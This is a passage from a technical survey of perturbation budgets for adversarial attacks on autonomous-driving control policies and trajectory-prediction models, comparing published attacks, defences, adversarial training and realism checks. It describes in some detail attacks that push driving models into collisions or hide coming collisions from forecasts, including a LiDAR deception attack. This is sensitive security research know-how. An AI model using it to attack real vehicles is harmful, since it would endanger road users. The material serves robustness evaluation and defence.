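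The models' error in predicting the car's own position at the end of the forecast rose from under 0.1 m to as much as 8 m. Over a 2 s forecast, an 8 m error along the road corresponds to a constant extra acceleration of 4 m/s². The result is hard to interpret because the same numerical limit applied to such different quantities. A better budget would give each quantity its own limit, based on the sensors' normal error.

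### Converting normalised actions into physical units

Many policies output normalised actions, which are numbers from −1 to 1 that the software scales to the vehicle's range. If the scaling is linear, the conversion is

physical change = normalised change · (maximum − minimum) / 2

A change of 0.1 is 0.5 m/s² on a scale that spans ±5 m/s², and 0.76 m/s² on one that spans ±7.6 m/s². Some software scales braking and speeding up separately. With a range from −8 to 3 m/s², a change of 0.1 is then 0.8 m/s² while braking and 0.3 m/s² while speeding up.

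The effect of a steering change also depends on speed, as with any curvature limit. Suppose the scale spans front-wheel angles of ±30°, so a change of 0.1 is 3°. With a 2.8 m wheelbase, this adds a curvature of 0.019 1/m. The extra lateral acceleration is 0.5 m/s² at 5 m/s but 4.2 m/s² at 15 m/s.

Throttle values have no fixed conversion to acceleration, because the acceleration from a given pedal position depends on speed, gear and slope. A test that changes throttle values therefore has to record the acceleration the car reached.

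### Occasional hostile actions and small added ones

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using a reward for good behaviour. In action-robust reinforcement learning, an adversary interferes with the policy's actions during training so that the policy learns to cope. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, introduced two versions. If a is the policy's action, ā the adversary's and α a number between 0 and 1, the vehicle carries out

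occasional hostile action: ā with probability α, otherwise a

small added action: (1 − α) · a + α · ā

Suppose acceleration can range from −5 to 5 m/s², α is 0.1, the policy outputs 2 m/s² and the adversary chooses full braking. In the first version, the car brakes at 5 m/s² in about one step out of ten. In the second, it accelerates at 0.9 · 2 − 0.1 · 5 = 1.3 m/s² at every step. The average acceleration is 1.3 m/s² in both, but only in the first version does it drop by 7 m/s² from one step to the next. At ten steps a second, that is a jerk of 70 m/s³, which no real car could follow.

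The second version changes the action by α · (ā − a), so the permitted change depends on the policy's action. If the policy outputs zero acceleration, the adversary can add or subtract 0.5 m/s². If it outputs the full 5 m/s², the adversary can subtract 1 m/s² but add nothing. The formula also sets an absolute limit, because the result always stays within the vehicle's range.

Tessler and colleagues compare the first version to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, as when a robot is heavier than expected. A hill has a similar effect on a car. A 5% gradient changes the acceleration by about 0.5 m/s², so α = 0.1 is a realistic disturbance for a car with this acceleration range when the policy outputs zero acceleration.

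That match is a coincidence, because the team chose α = 0.1 after trying values from 0.01 to 0.2 on a simulated hopping robot and finding that 0.1 worked well there. The resulting policies often did better than ordinary ones even without disturbances. But in a pole-balancing task, the occasional version did worse than ordinary training, possibly because the adversary was too strong. The team also mentions that α could depend on the situation, so a car could use a smaller α for steering at high speed.

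Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked the actions of trained policies. They compared a limit on the change at each step with a limit on the total change over several steps. Under the second limit, an attacker can plan ahead and save the changes for the moments when they do most harm. These attacks did significantly more damage for the same total change.

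However, a total budget can't replace a limit per step. Ten steps of up to 0.5 m/s² each allow a total change of 5 m/s², and an attacker limited only by that total could apply all of it in a single step. Lee and colleagues suggest that a budget could represent the energy needed to influence an actuator, or how hard the attack is to notice, but neither interpretation establishes what is normal for a driver.

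### Limits on the size and number of input changes

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested policies that controlled only acceleration, from −7.6 to 7.6 m/s², in a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic. At each step, a learned adversary chose an acceleration likely to cause a collision, then changed the policy's observations to push its output towards that value. The adversary could change each observation by at most 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05, depending on the test.

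The team's own policy completed every turn when there was no attack, and 96%, 74.5% and 87.2% of turns at the three limits. The policy did better at 0.05 than at 0.03, which is odd because the larger limit permits every change that the smaller one does. Unless the team retrained the policy for each limit, the adversary must have missed stronger attacks at 0.05, so the success rates are not worst-case results.

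A maximum change of 0.1 appears only in a separate test of how sensitive the policies were at five sampled observations. In that test, the output of the team's policy changed by at most 0.1, which would be 0.76 m/s² if the output is normalised. But in another test, random noise of 0.05 changed it by up to 0.15, so five observations were probably too few to find the largest response. A standard policy called TD3 also looked stable in the five-observation test, but small changes to the command can add up over many steps, and TD3 completed only about 5% of turns when the adversary attacked with a limit of 0.05.

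*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), a follow-up by Wei, Fan and colleagues, also limited how often the adversary could act, to at most 5 of the 30 steps in each left turn. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) had already used a similar cap for attacks, but the follow-up also used it to train a policy. The table shows how often three of the policies collided.

| Policy | No attack | Limit 0.03 | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.07 |
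|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (standard training) | 0% | 82.2% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| SAC_Lag (trained with a safety constraint) | 3.7% | 31.8% | 50.5% | 61.3% |
| Wei and colleagues | 0% | 3.7% | 4.4% | 38.7% |

Attacking five well-timed steps was enough to make the standard policy crash in most turns. The new policy did much better, but it had trained against the same kind of adversary. It also drove more slowly, averaging 11 m/s without an attack compared with 13 m/s for PPO, which may account for part of its advantage.

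Wei and colleagues justify the cap of five steps by arguing that dangerous disturbances are rare in real traffic. That is a sensible reason for having a cap, but they did not derive the number five from driving data. Because the cap counts steps, its effect also depends on how long a step lasts. Five steps of braking at 7.6 m/s² slow a car by 3.8 m/s if each step lasts 0.1 s, but bring it to a halt from 15 m/s if each lasts 0.5 s. Stating the cap in seconds would avoid this problem, and an hourly rate of sensor errors would tie it to normal driving.

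Neither study ties the size of the input changes to normal driving either, and both list the limits without units. A change of 0.05 is 5 cm, an ordinary measurement error, if the policy receives distances in metres, but 10 m if it receives them as a fraction of the 200 m range within which it observes other vehicles.

The commands are limited only by the vehicle's command range, which Fan and colleagues took from earlier work as realistic. This range is plausible for hard braking on a dry road. But at 13 m/s, a 1,500 kg car with 100 kW of power can speed up at no more than about 5 m/s², so some of the simulated accelerations could be impossible for an ordinary car.

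Xiong and Chang use a much looser cap of 30 attacked steps in an episode of at most 50. Their attack gives the policy either an old camera image or old readings of speed and route, ten steps out of date. These inputs are genuine, so they are more plausible than arbitrary changes, but the team did not base the ten-step delay on measured sensor delays. One policy that controlled steering and throttle collided in 6.8% of episodes without the attack and 35.6% with it. With delays at random times, it collided in only 4% of episodes, although more steps were affected (29.5 on average, compared with 24.2). The number of attacked steps is therefore a poor measure of harm unless the timing is also known.

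### Limits built into driver-assistance systems

Other parts of a driving system may change a policy's output before it reaches the wheels. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked complete driving systems in the CARLA simulator by placing printed patterns in the scene. Some patterns misled the neural network, but other parts of the system overrode its output. For example, two of the three systems steer towards the next GPS point on the route if the network's planned path points too far away from it. A test should therefore record both the network's output and the command the vehicle receives.

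Driver-assistance systems such as adaptive cruise control commonly restrict commands in a simpler way. They limit both the command and how quickly it can change. If u(t) is the acceleration command and r the maximum rate of change, the permitted range at each step is

max(u_min, u(t−1) − r · Δt) ≤ u(t) ≤ min(u_max, u(t−1) + r · Δt)

Suppose the acceleration command must stay between −3.5 and 2 m/s² and can change by at most 5 m/s³, and the system runs at 10 Hz. A policy that normally outputs 1 m/s² outputs −6 m/s² during five attacked steps. Without limits, the car ends up 3.5 m/s slower than it would have been without the attack. With them, the command falls by only 0.5 m/s² per step, reaches −1.5 m/s² and then recovers at the same rate, so the car ends up 1.25 m/s slower.

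The same approach works for steering when applied to lateral acceleration, and it avoids the weakness of a fixed curvature limit at high speed. If lateral acceleration can change by at most 5 m/s³, the curvature can change by 0.005 1/m per step at 10 m/s, but only by a ninth of that at 30 m/s.

In a direct attack, these limits can serve as the budget, because they describe the commands that the car would accept. In an input attack, the simulated vehicle should apply the limits both with and without the attack. Otherwise, the comparison would mix the effect of the attack with that of the limits. Recording the policy's original command, before it is limited, also helps, since a limiter can hide how badly the policy failed.

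Such limits, like the standards for these systems, are a poor guide to how people drive. A budget based on them would allow steady braking at 3.5 m/s² on an empty motorway, for example, although a percentile limit for that speed would probably exclude it. A budget based on cruise control would also leave out false emergency stops, because automatic emergency braking has to brake much harder than cruise control does.

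Limits on small added changes might be better based on the difference between the acceleration a car's software requests and the acceleration the car achieves. Hills, wind, heavy loads and worn brakes cause such differences in everyday driving. A high percentile of these differences, calculated separately for different speeds, would give a relative limit in m/s².

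## How the budget changes the measured robustness of a model

Researchers usually measure a model's robustness by how much its prediction error rises under attack. The perturbation budget can change that rise by more than a factor of ten. In one 2025 experiment, a model's average error on the same recorded drives was 0.25 m under the strictest attack and 4 m under the loosest. The budget explains only part of such gaps, because attacks also differ in how well they search for the worst change, and studies differ in how they score the predictions.

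### Early results with limits taken from data

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues ran their search attack on ten combinations of models and datasets, with a position limit of 1 m and three-sigma limits on speed and acceleration. The attack raised average displacement error (ADE) by a mean of 167% and final displacement error (FDE) by a mean of 150%. In 62.2% of the attacks, the average deviation exceeded half a lane. In one simulated case with a position limit of 0.5 m, a car in the next lane seemed to be changing lanes, and the self-driving car's planning logic made it brake at 12 m/s², which is more than most tyres can deliver.

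Percentages like these depend heavily on the error without an attack. The table shows the results for Trajectron++, a widely used prediction model that can also take a map as input.

| Dataset | Forecast length | ADE without attack | ADE under attack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape | 3 s | 1.31 m | 7.11 m | 5.80 m (443%) |
| NGSIM | 5 s | 2.31 m | 9.64 m | 7.33 m (317%) |
| nuScenes, without map | 6 s | 5.31 m | 8.73 m | 3.42 m (64%) |
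| nuScenes, with map | 6 s | 2.69 m | 6.81 m | 4.12 m (153%) |

On nuScenes, the model's error under attack is almost 2 m lower with the map than without it. However, the attack causes a percentage rise in error that is more than twice as large with the map, which makes the model look less robust. Studies should therefore report the error with and without the attack, as well as the percentage rise.

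The acceleration limits do not explain the differences between datasets. NGSIM had by far the strictest limit (1.5 m/s², compared with 9.9 m/s² for Apolloscape), but its error in metres rose more. The datasets also differ in traffic, sampling rate and forecast length, any of which could affect the error more than the budget does.

A comparison is fairer when only one limit changes and the dataset stays the same. On Apolloscape, the three models' ADE rose by 239% with a position limit of 1 m and by 86% with a limit of 0.2 m. Reducing the limit to a fifth of its original value therefore left more than a third of the increase in ADE.

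### Corrected limits and a stronger attack

Cao and colleagues repeated the search attack on 150 nuScenes scenes, against Trajectron++ and a newer model, AgentFormer. They then reran it with corrected limits (fixed values and a limit on curvature) and compared both versions with their own attack, AdvDO. The table shows the ADE in metres.

| Model | No attack | Search attack | Share of its paths over the curvature limit | Search attack, corrected limits | AdvDO |
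|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 10% | 1.88 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer, without map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 9% | 2.20 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++, with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 12% | 1.93 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++, without map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 14% | 2.17 | 3.58 |

The corrected limits removed about 90% or more of the search attack's effect on every model. Impossible paths probably don't explain the whole drop, because only about one path in ten broke the curvature limit. For AgentFormer with a map, each of those paths would have had to add 4.6 m of error to account for it. The new limits probably also shrank many changes that a car could have driven.

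All four models would look robust if judged only by the corrected search attack. AdvDO also stayed within limits on acceleration and curvature, but it raised the error by 70 to 85%. A small error under a strict budget may therefore show only that the attack's search was poor.

Mohan and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they kept the budget fixed and changed only the search. A single step to the edge of the budget raised the final error by 1.8 to 2.9 m, whereas ten smaller steps within the same budget often raised it by more than 5 m, and by almost 8 m in the worst case.

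AdvDO outperforms the search attack partly because it searches better and partly because its limits are looser. Its position limit is only a soft penalty, and the car may reach the start of the forecast at a different speed or heading from the recording. When Cao and colleagues required the position, speed and heading to match at that moment, the attack kept only 21 to 45% of its effect. Some of the lost effect may have come from the model correctly forecasting a changed drive.

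The same attack on the same model and dataset can give very different results. On Trajectron++ with a map, the search attack added 4.12 m of error when Zhang and colleagues ran it and 0.65 m when Cao and colleagues did. Zhang's team allowed up to 100 search steps and Cao's team 30. The two teams also used different sets of scenes and may have scored the model's alternative forecasts differently.

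A larger prediction error does not necessarily lead to more crashes. Cao and colleagues fed the attacked forecasts to two simple planners. The first always stayed in the middle of its lane. It collided in 26 of 150 cases when it followed a six-second plan to the end, and in 12 when it replanned every half second. The second could leave its lane to avoid traffic. It collided in 10 cases without replanning and 7 with it, but drove off the road in 43 and 23. The figures include no baseline without an attack, so the planners might have failed in some of these cases anyway. The effect of replanning is clearer, because a wrong forecast does less damage if the car soon makes a new one.

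### One model under four attacks

In 2025, Schumann and colleagues compared several attacks on Trajectron++ using the simulated left turns in L-GAP. The table shows the attacks designed to maximise ADE, all with a position limit of 0.9 m on the observed path.

| Attack | ADE | Mean acceleration | Largest shift of the observed path (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² | none |
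| Changes to positions | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² | 0.77 m |
| Search attack | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² | 0.71 m |
| Changes to control actions | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² | 0.84 m |
| Changes to control actions, future path also limited | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² | 0.15 m |

Changing the positions produced four times the error of changing the control actions, although the shifts were slightly smaller. The short time step probably explains much of this difference. If an attack moves only the last observed position forward by 0.42 m, the car seems to have gained 4.2 m/s within 0.1 s. A model that extrapolates this speed misses by about 5.5 m after 1.2 s, which is the FDE the search attack reached. With positions half a second apart, the same shift adds only 0.84 m/s.

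The time step also helps explain why the search attack gives such different results on two datasets. On nuScenes, with two positions per second, it raised the error by 21 to 35% in tests by Cao and colleagues, and most of its paths respected the curvature limit. On L-GAP, with ten positions per second, it multiplied the error by 27 and required an average acceleration of about five times gravity. When Yin and colleagues examined the search attack, they also found milder accelerations than on L-GAP. About 37% of its paths needed between 2.15 and 4.17 m/s², and only about 10% needed more.

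Schumann and colleagues instead blame the missing relative limits and suspect that the crashes recorded in L-GAP loosened the absolute limits. They did not test this suspicion, for example by removing the crashes and rerunning the attack. It is plausible for the search attack, but the attacks on control actions also had relative limits, so the crashes can hardly have affected those attacks.

The drop from 4.045 to 1.030 m reflects both the budget and a difference between the attacks. One attack moves positions freely and the other changes acceleration and curvature, so they search different sets of paths in different ways. The last two rows of the table are easier to compare because both attacks change control actions and differ only in how they treat the future path.

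Even that comparison exaggerates the effect of the stricter budget. With the future path limited, the ADE reached 0.581 m when Schumann and colleagues aimed the attack at FDE instead. Both attacks were under the same limits, so the attack aimed at ADE missed changes that would have more than doubled the ADE it produced. The worst case under this budget is therefore at least 0.581 m, five times the error without an attack. Limiting the future path cut the added ADE by about half (from 0.94 to 0.47 m) for the attacks aimed at FDE, compared with 85% for those aimed at ADE.

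Some of the remaining error may again come from correct forecasts, because the attack changes the car's future path but ADE still compares the forecast with the recorded path.

Ranking the attacks by predicted collisions instead of ADE can also reverse their order. The model predicted a collision with the ego vehicle in 1.5% of its forecasts for the recorded drives. That share fell to 0.7% under the position attack, which had the largest ADE, and rose to 2.1% under the strictest attack. Schumann and colleagues explain that large errors often move the predicted turn far enough to avoid the oncoming car.

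The 2026 journal version by Schumann and colleagues again reports significant increases in prediction errors and collision rates. Its datasets probably include L-GAP and rounD, because the group's later study of randomized smoothing follows it in using both.

### A collision after almost normal driving

In 2025, Schumann and colleagues described a "false-negative collision attack", which hides a coming collision from the forecast. When the attack changed control actions, 72% of the altered paths led to a collision, even though the largest shift in the observed path averaged only 7 cm. The mean acceleration was 0.85 m/s².

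Tightening the position limit on the observed path from 0.9 to 0.1 m would barely have hindered this attack. The observed path only has to look normal, and the attack does its damage in the next 1.2 s, where no position limit applied. At 10 m/s, a curvature change of 0.05 1/m moves a car 3.6 m sideways in that time, enough to turn a near miss into a crash.

ADE was 0.123 m, almost the same as without an attack, so it did not reflect the danger. This is because ADE compares the forecast with the recorded turn rather than with the path that ended in a collision.

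It is less clear that the model made an avoidable mistake, because no model can know from the past alone that a car driving normally is about to swerve. A useful control would combine the altered future with the unaltered past. If the forecasts missed just as many collisions, the tiny changes to the past would have contributed little. The result would still matter for safety, since the ego vehicle has almost no time to react, but it would be more an argument for cautious planning than evidence that the model was fooled.

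### How the error grows with the position limit

In 2026, Schumann and colleagues ran the attack on control actions with three position limits. They tested Trajectron++ and ADAPT, another recent prediction model, on L-GAP and on the roundabouts in rounD. The table shows the ADE in metres when no defence is used.

| Model and dataset | No attack | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
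| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.747 |

On L-GAP, the error of Trajectron++ rises slowly as the position limit increases, then sharply between 0.5 and 1 m. On rounD, more than three quarters of the increase in its error has already occurred at 0.25 m, while ADAPT's error barely changes even at 1 m. Testing at a single position limit would not have shown these patterns. Neither model is more robust in general, because Trajectron++ has the lower error on L-GAP at every limit and ADAPT has the lower error on rounD whenever there is an attack.

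The results also show that a budget by itself does little to determine the measured robustness. In 2025, the error of Trajectron++ on L-GAP was 0.115 m without an attack and 0.250 m with a position limit of 0.9 m and a limited future path. In 2026, it was 0.473 m without an attack and 2.057 m with a limit of 1 m. An extra 10 cm can hardly explain an eightfold difference under attack, so the training or other settings must have mattered more.

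Schumann and colleagues found an even stranger pattern on rounD when they tested their STEP platform in 2025. The table shows the ADE, in metres, of the best of six forecasts for models trained only on rounD and attacked directly.

| Model | No attack | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.74 | 1.82 | 1.99 | 2.32 |
| AutoBot | 1.65 | 14.48 | 14.47 | 14.49 |
| Wayformer | 1.36 | 10.18 | 10.16 | 10.23 |

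AutoBot's error stayed between 14.47 and 14.50 m at every limit, even when the attack had targeted one of the other two models. The team concluded that attacks transfer easily from one model to another, so an attacker would not need access to the model in the car.

Transfer would explain why an attack on one model harms another, but not why the size and target of the attack made no difference. Something that all the altered drives share could also have caused the errors. The attack smooths each path to keep acceleration and curvature reasonable, and the team suggests that this smoothing is why ADAPT sometimes did better on altered drives than on the originals. The same smoothing may have made AutoBot and Wayformer less accurate. Running the recorded drives through the whole procedure with the change set to zero would show whether it did, and would be a sensible control for any attack of this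 kind.

There is some evidence in the 2026 study that the conversion alone did not cause Trajectron++'s error to jump to 4.989 m. One of the defences passes slightly noisy control actions through a kinematic model, much as the attack does. With this defence, the model's error on rounD drives without an attack was only 0.533 m. It should have been far larger if the conversion alone were responsible.

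### Fixing the error and measuring the change

Li and colleagues report that DTP-Attack raised ADE by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2. Because the attack searches for the smallest change that reaches a set error, these factors mostly reflect the target ADEs the team chose, 7.5 m on nuScenes and 3.5 m on Apolloscape. Without a map, the attacked models had ADEs of 8.15 and 8.27 m on nuScenes and 4.23 and 4.68 m on Apolloscape, slightly above the targets. The largest factor, 4.2, came from the model with the lowest error before the attack.

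In this kind of test, the size of the change is the better measure of robustness. On nuScenes, the average change was 0.12 m for Trajectron++ without a map and 0.45 m with one. With the map, the average error reached only 4.05 m, well short of the target, so the search probably failed in many scenes. Both results suggest that the map made the model more robust, although Li and colleagues did not report how many of the changed paths a car could drive.

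### A defence can help under one budget and hurt under another

In their 2026 study of randomized smoothing, Schumann and colleagues averaged each forecast over 20 noisy copies of the observed path. The noise can apply to the positions or the control actions. The table shows the ADE in metres on L-GAP with and without the lowest level of control noise.

| Model | No attack | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
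|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
| Trajectron++ with smoothing | 0.637 | 0.749 | 0.762 | 2.563 |
| ADAPT | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |
| ADAPT with smoothing | 1.164 | 1.509 | 1.558 | 1.428 |

A study of Trajectron++ that used only the 0.5 m limit would recommend smoothing as a defence, while one that used only 0.25 m or 1 m would reject it. For ADAPT, smoothing helps at every limit and does not worsen performance in normal driving. Adding noise to the positions helped Trajectron++ at all three limits, but on L-GAP it reduced the error by at most 4%.

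Training Trajectron++ with control noise on rounD produced the largest gain. At the smallest position limit, its error fell from 4.989 to 0.487 m, but its error in normal driving rose from 0.116 to 0.376 m. An attack aimed at the averaged forecast could also do more damage than one aimed at the original model.

Zhang and colleagues tested defences on Apolloscape, assuming that the attacker knew the defence and could adapt to it. They trained models on smoothed paths with random changes added, using the same limits as the attack. This reduced the error under attack by 26% but raised the error in normal driving by 11%.

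Another defense smoothed only the paths whose acceleration varied suspiciously. The detector caught 88% of the altered paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones. This selective smoothing cut the error under attack by 12% and raised the normal error by 6%. The detection rate also depends on the budget, because limits on how often the acceleration changes would leave less variation to detect.

### Adversarial training with unrealistic examples

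Adversarial training alternates between finding changes that make the current model fail and adjusting the model to reduce its error on them. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a version for trajectory prediction, where most leading models produce a range of possible futures instead of a single answer. The budget determines which driving the model learns from. If it allows impossible paths, the model uses part of its capacity on inputs it will never encounter.

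Cao and colleagues trained AgentFormer on examples from either the search attack or AdvDO and tested both versions. The miss rate in the table is the share of forecasts that strayed too far from the true path.

| Training | Miss rate without attack | Miss rate under AdvDO | ADE under the search attack | ADE under AdvDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.2% | 44.0% | 2.34 m | 3.39 m |
| With the search attack | 37.8% | 42.2% | 2.72 m | 2.81 m |
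| With AdvDO | 35.1% | 36.4% | 2.42 m | 2.54 m |

Training with the search attack made the model perform worse in normal driving and even against the search attack. It helped somewhat against AdvDO, but less than training with AdvDO did. Cao and colleagues suggest the search attack's unrealistic paths could be the reason.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of realism. AdvDO is also the stronger attack, and only about one in ten search paths broke the curvature limit for this model. The model trained with AdvDO did better against both attacks, so its advantage does not come merely from training on the attack used in the test. Training with AdvDO both with and without its control limits would help isolate the effect of realism.

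Even the better version raised the miss rate in normal driving by 6.9 percentage points compared with ordinary training, while lowering it by 7.6 points under attack. Attacks would have to make up almost half of all driving before the training reduced the total number of misses. Misses under attack may be more dangerous, but hardly by enough to justify the training for a car that is rarely or never attacked.

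Cao and colleagues had more success with changes that did not target the model's errors. They used AdvDO to move cars forward, backward, left or right at random and added the resulting paths to the training data. AgentFormer's average displacement error (ADE) in normal driving fell from 1.83 to 1.69 m.

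## Checking that attacks are realistic and reporting the budget

An attack can stay within every limit in its budget and still produce a path that no person would drive, for example by braking at the limit in every step. Researchers therefore have to check the finished paths as well as the limits. They should first run all checks on the unaltered recordings, because real driving often fails them too.

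### Recorded driving fails realism checks

In *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026) tested models that generate motorway manoeuvres. They set fixed limits of 0.8 g (7.8 m/s²) on combined acceleration, 3 m/s² on lateral acceleration and 5 m/s³ on lateral jerk. They also checked acceleration along the road and sideways speed. The table shows how often the recorded manoeuvres failed.

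| Manoeuvre of the other car | Failed at least one check | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in, left | 4.1% | Sideways speed (2.7%) |
| Cut-in, right | 14.7% | Acceleration along the road (14.1%) |
| Cut-out, left | 0.5% | Acceleration along the road (0.3%) |
| Cut-out, right | 11.7% | Acceleration along the road (7.7%) |
| Crossing several lanes, left | 15.7% | Sideways speed (12.2%) |
| Crossing several lanes, right | 23.3% | Acceleration along the road (18.7%) |

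Recorded paths can also be invalid, so a study that finds 15% of its attack paths invalid needs to check whether the recordings could have the same rate before calling the attack unrealistic. Mammen and colleagues therefore subtract the pass rate of recorded paths from that of generated paths. For one model, the pass rate for crossing several lanes to the left fell from 84.3% to 74.5%, mainly because far more paths broke the jerk limit.

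They attribute the recorded failures to aggressive driving beyond comfort limits, but this can't explain all of them. Of the recorded crossings to the right, 10.4% exceeded 7.8 m/s² of combined acceleration, while only 1.2% exceeded the lateral limit. At least 9% must therefore have exceeded 7 m/s² along the road, which is close to emergency braking. Measurement noise is a likelier cause for many of these. A difference of zero between generated and recorded paths therefore means that the generated paths are no worse than the recordings, which may themselves be poor.

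An attack study can compare each altered path with its own original, which is more precise than comparing overall failure rates. If ten of 100 drives fail the check before the attack and ten different ones fail afterwards, the overall rate hasn't changed, but the attack has made ten passing drives fail. Counting the drives that pass before and fail afterwards reveals this.

Checks on traffic rules have the same problem. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, replayed recorded Waymo drives and ran automatic checks on all moving road users. The checks flagged a collision in 5.2% of scenes, a road user off the road in 14.4% and a traffic light violation in 20.7%. Real collisions are much rarer than that. The off-road check counts a vehicle if any corner of its box crosses the road edge, and the traffic light check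 also counts cars that remain stopped at a green light.

### Violation rates and time spent at a limit

A violation rate is the share of paths, or of time steps, that break a limit. If the attack clips its control values, the rate for limits on those values is zero by construction, so the check is only informative for limits the attack did not enforce, such as jerk or combined acceleration. The rate should also be calculated from the final positions, because the ego vehicle observes those.

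Cao and colleagues counted violations by path and checked only curvature. The formula for the violation rate in their supplement swaps the numerator and denominator, so a rate of 14% would come out as about 7. Researchers should state whether they counted paths or steps, because one bad step in a 24-step path makes the whole path a violation but is only 4% of the steps.

An attack that stays exactly at a limit does not raise the violation rate. Evaluators can detect it by counting the steps at which the altered value lies within, say, 1% of the limit and finding the longest unbroken run, then comparing both figures with the same measurements from the recordings. If drivers who brake at 4 m/s² usually hold that for 0.5 s and the attack holds it for 1.2 s, the budget allows braking of ordinary strength to last unusually long.

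### Averages and whole distributions

In 2025, Schumann and colleagues compared the mean acceleration and curvature of altered and unaltered drives, which was enough to show that the position attacks produced impossible paths. But a mean can miss brief, hard braking. A car that brakes at 5.6 m/s² in one of eleven steps and holds its speed in the others has a mean of 0.51 m/s², the same as the unaltered drives.

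Their averages also cover only the observed part of the path, so they exclude the swerve in the attack that hides a coming collision. If an attack changes the future path, that part needs the same checks.

The largest acceleration in each path complements the mean. Yin and colleagues compared attacks by this measure, taking 6 m/s² as a typical maximum for an ordinary car. About 28% of their own paths never exceeded 0.37 m/s². But the mean and maximum together can fail to reveal unnatural driving. Suppose one car accelerates at 2 m/s² for six steps and then brakes at 2 m/s² for six, while another switches between the two at every step. Both have the same mean, maximum and distribution of acceleration. The acceleration changes sign once in the first path and eleven times in the second, so a comparison should also include jerk and sign changes.

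A common measure for comparing two distributions is the Jensen-Shannon distance. Divide the values into bins, let p be the share of recorded values in each bin and q the share of altered ones, and let m = (p + q)/2. Then

distance = √( ½ · Σ p · ln(p/m) + ½ · Σ q · ln(q/m) )

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 0.83 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose 90% of recorded paths have at most two sign changes, 9% have three to five and 1% have more, while the shares for altered paths are 50%, 30% and 20%. The distance between the two distributions is then 0.33, which is a clear difference.

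Rare errors hardly affect the distance between the distributions of altered and recorded values. If one altered value in 1,000 is an impossible jolt and all others match the recordings, the distance is only 0.02. Wang, Xiang and colleagues measured distances between 0.009 and 0.054 for speed and turning rate in entire traffic simulators, so 0.02 would look like a good result. A distribution check therefore cannot replace a check of every path. Computing the distance between two random halves of the recordings shows how much of the measured distance is due to chance.

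Cao and colleagues also measured how closely the altered path follows the original, using the Fréchet distance, which depends on the widest gap between two curves. The distance was 0.25 for the search attack and 0.14 and 0.06 for two versions of their own attack. This measure helps to judge whether the manoeuvre is still the same, but not whether a car can drive the path.

### Detectors

A detector tests whether the ego vehicle could tell an attack from normal driving. Zhang and colleagues compared a simple threshold on the variance of acceleration with a support vector machine, a standard classifier, that used the size and direction of the acceleration. The threshold worked better, flagging 88% of attacks, but it also flagged 27% of normal paths.

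The rule may have raised so many false alarms because ordinary braking can have a higher variance than repeated switching between speeding up and slowing down. A driver who cruises for half the window and then brakes at 4 m/s² has a variance of 4, while a car that alternates between 1 and −1 m/s² has a variance of only 1, so the rule would flag the ordinary braking first. Braking at a constant rate throughout the window has a variance of zero, however hard the braking is.

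Smooth attacks can also get past defences. In one case, Zhang and colleagues hid a real lane change from the forecast, so the ego vehicle recognised it 2.5 s late. Smoothing barely helped because the altered path was already smooth. Zhang and colleagues also set up both detectors using random changes to normal paths, so a detector trained on optimised attacks might catch more.

*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that corrupts the ego vehicle's laser-based estimate of another car's position and heading, sometimes reversing the heading between two frames. The paper's detector flags a scene if at least two heading changes are too large for a kinematic model, and it caught 178 of 400 attacks (44.5%). The model's limits were loose, since a wheelbase of 2.5 m and a steering angle of 1 rad allow a turning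 radius of 1.6 m, far tighter than any ordinary car can manage.

Newer detectors learn what normal driving looks like. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) describes two common approaches. One trains a network to compress and rebuild normal paths, then marks a path as abnormal if the rebuilding error is large. The other marks a path as abnormal if the prediction error is large. Prediction error is a poor test of realism here because the attack is designed to cause it. A detector that used the attacked model would flag a successful attack even if the driving was ordinary.

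A learned detector may also recognise only the attacks it was trained on. *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories* (2023) therefore tests detectors on two kinds of attack, one that causes any large error and one that pushes the forecast sideways, to check whether they detect unfamiliar patterns.

The most direct test is to train a new classifier on equal numbers of recorded and altered paths, then test it on drives it has not seen. An accuracy near 50% means it found no difference, though a better classifier still might. The recorded paths must pass through the same smoothing and kinematic model as the altered ones, because otherwise the classifier may just learn to recognise the processing.

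### Realism scores for simulated traffic

The best-known realism score comes from Waymo's *Sim Agents* challenge, which ranks traffic simulators. A simulator receives one second of a recorded scene and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The score then measures how probable the recorded future is, given the spread of the simulated ones. The 2025 version of the score, used for the current leaderboard, has ten measures:

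- motion: speed, turning rate, acceleration and the change in turning rate
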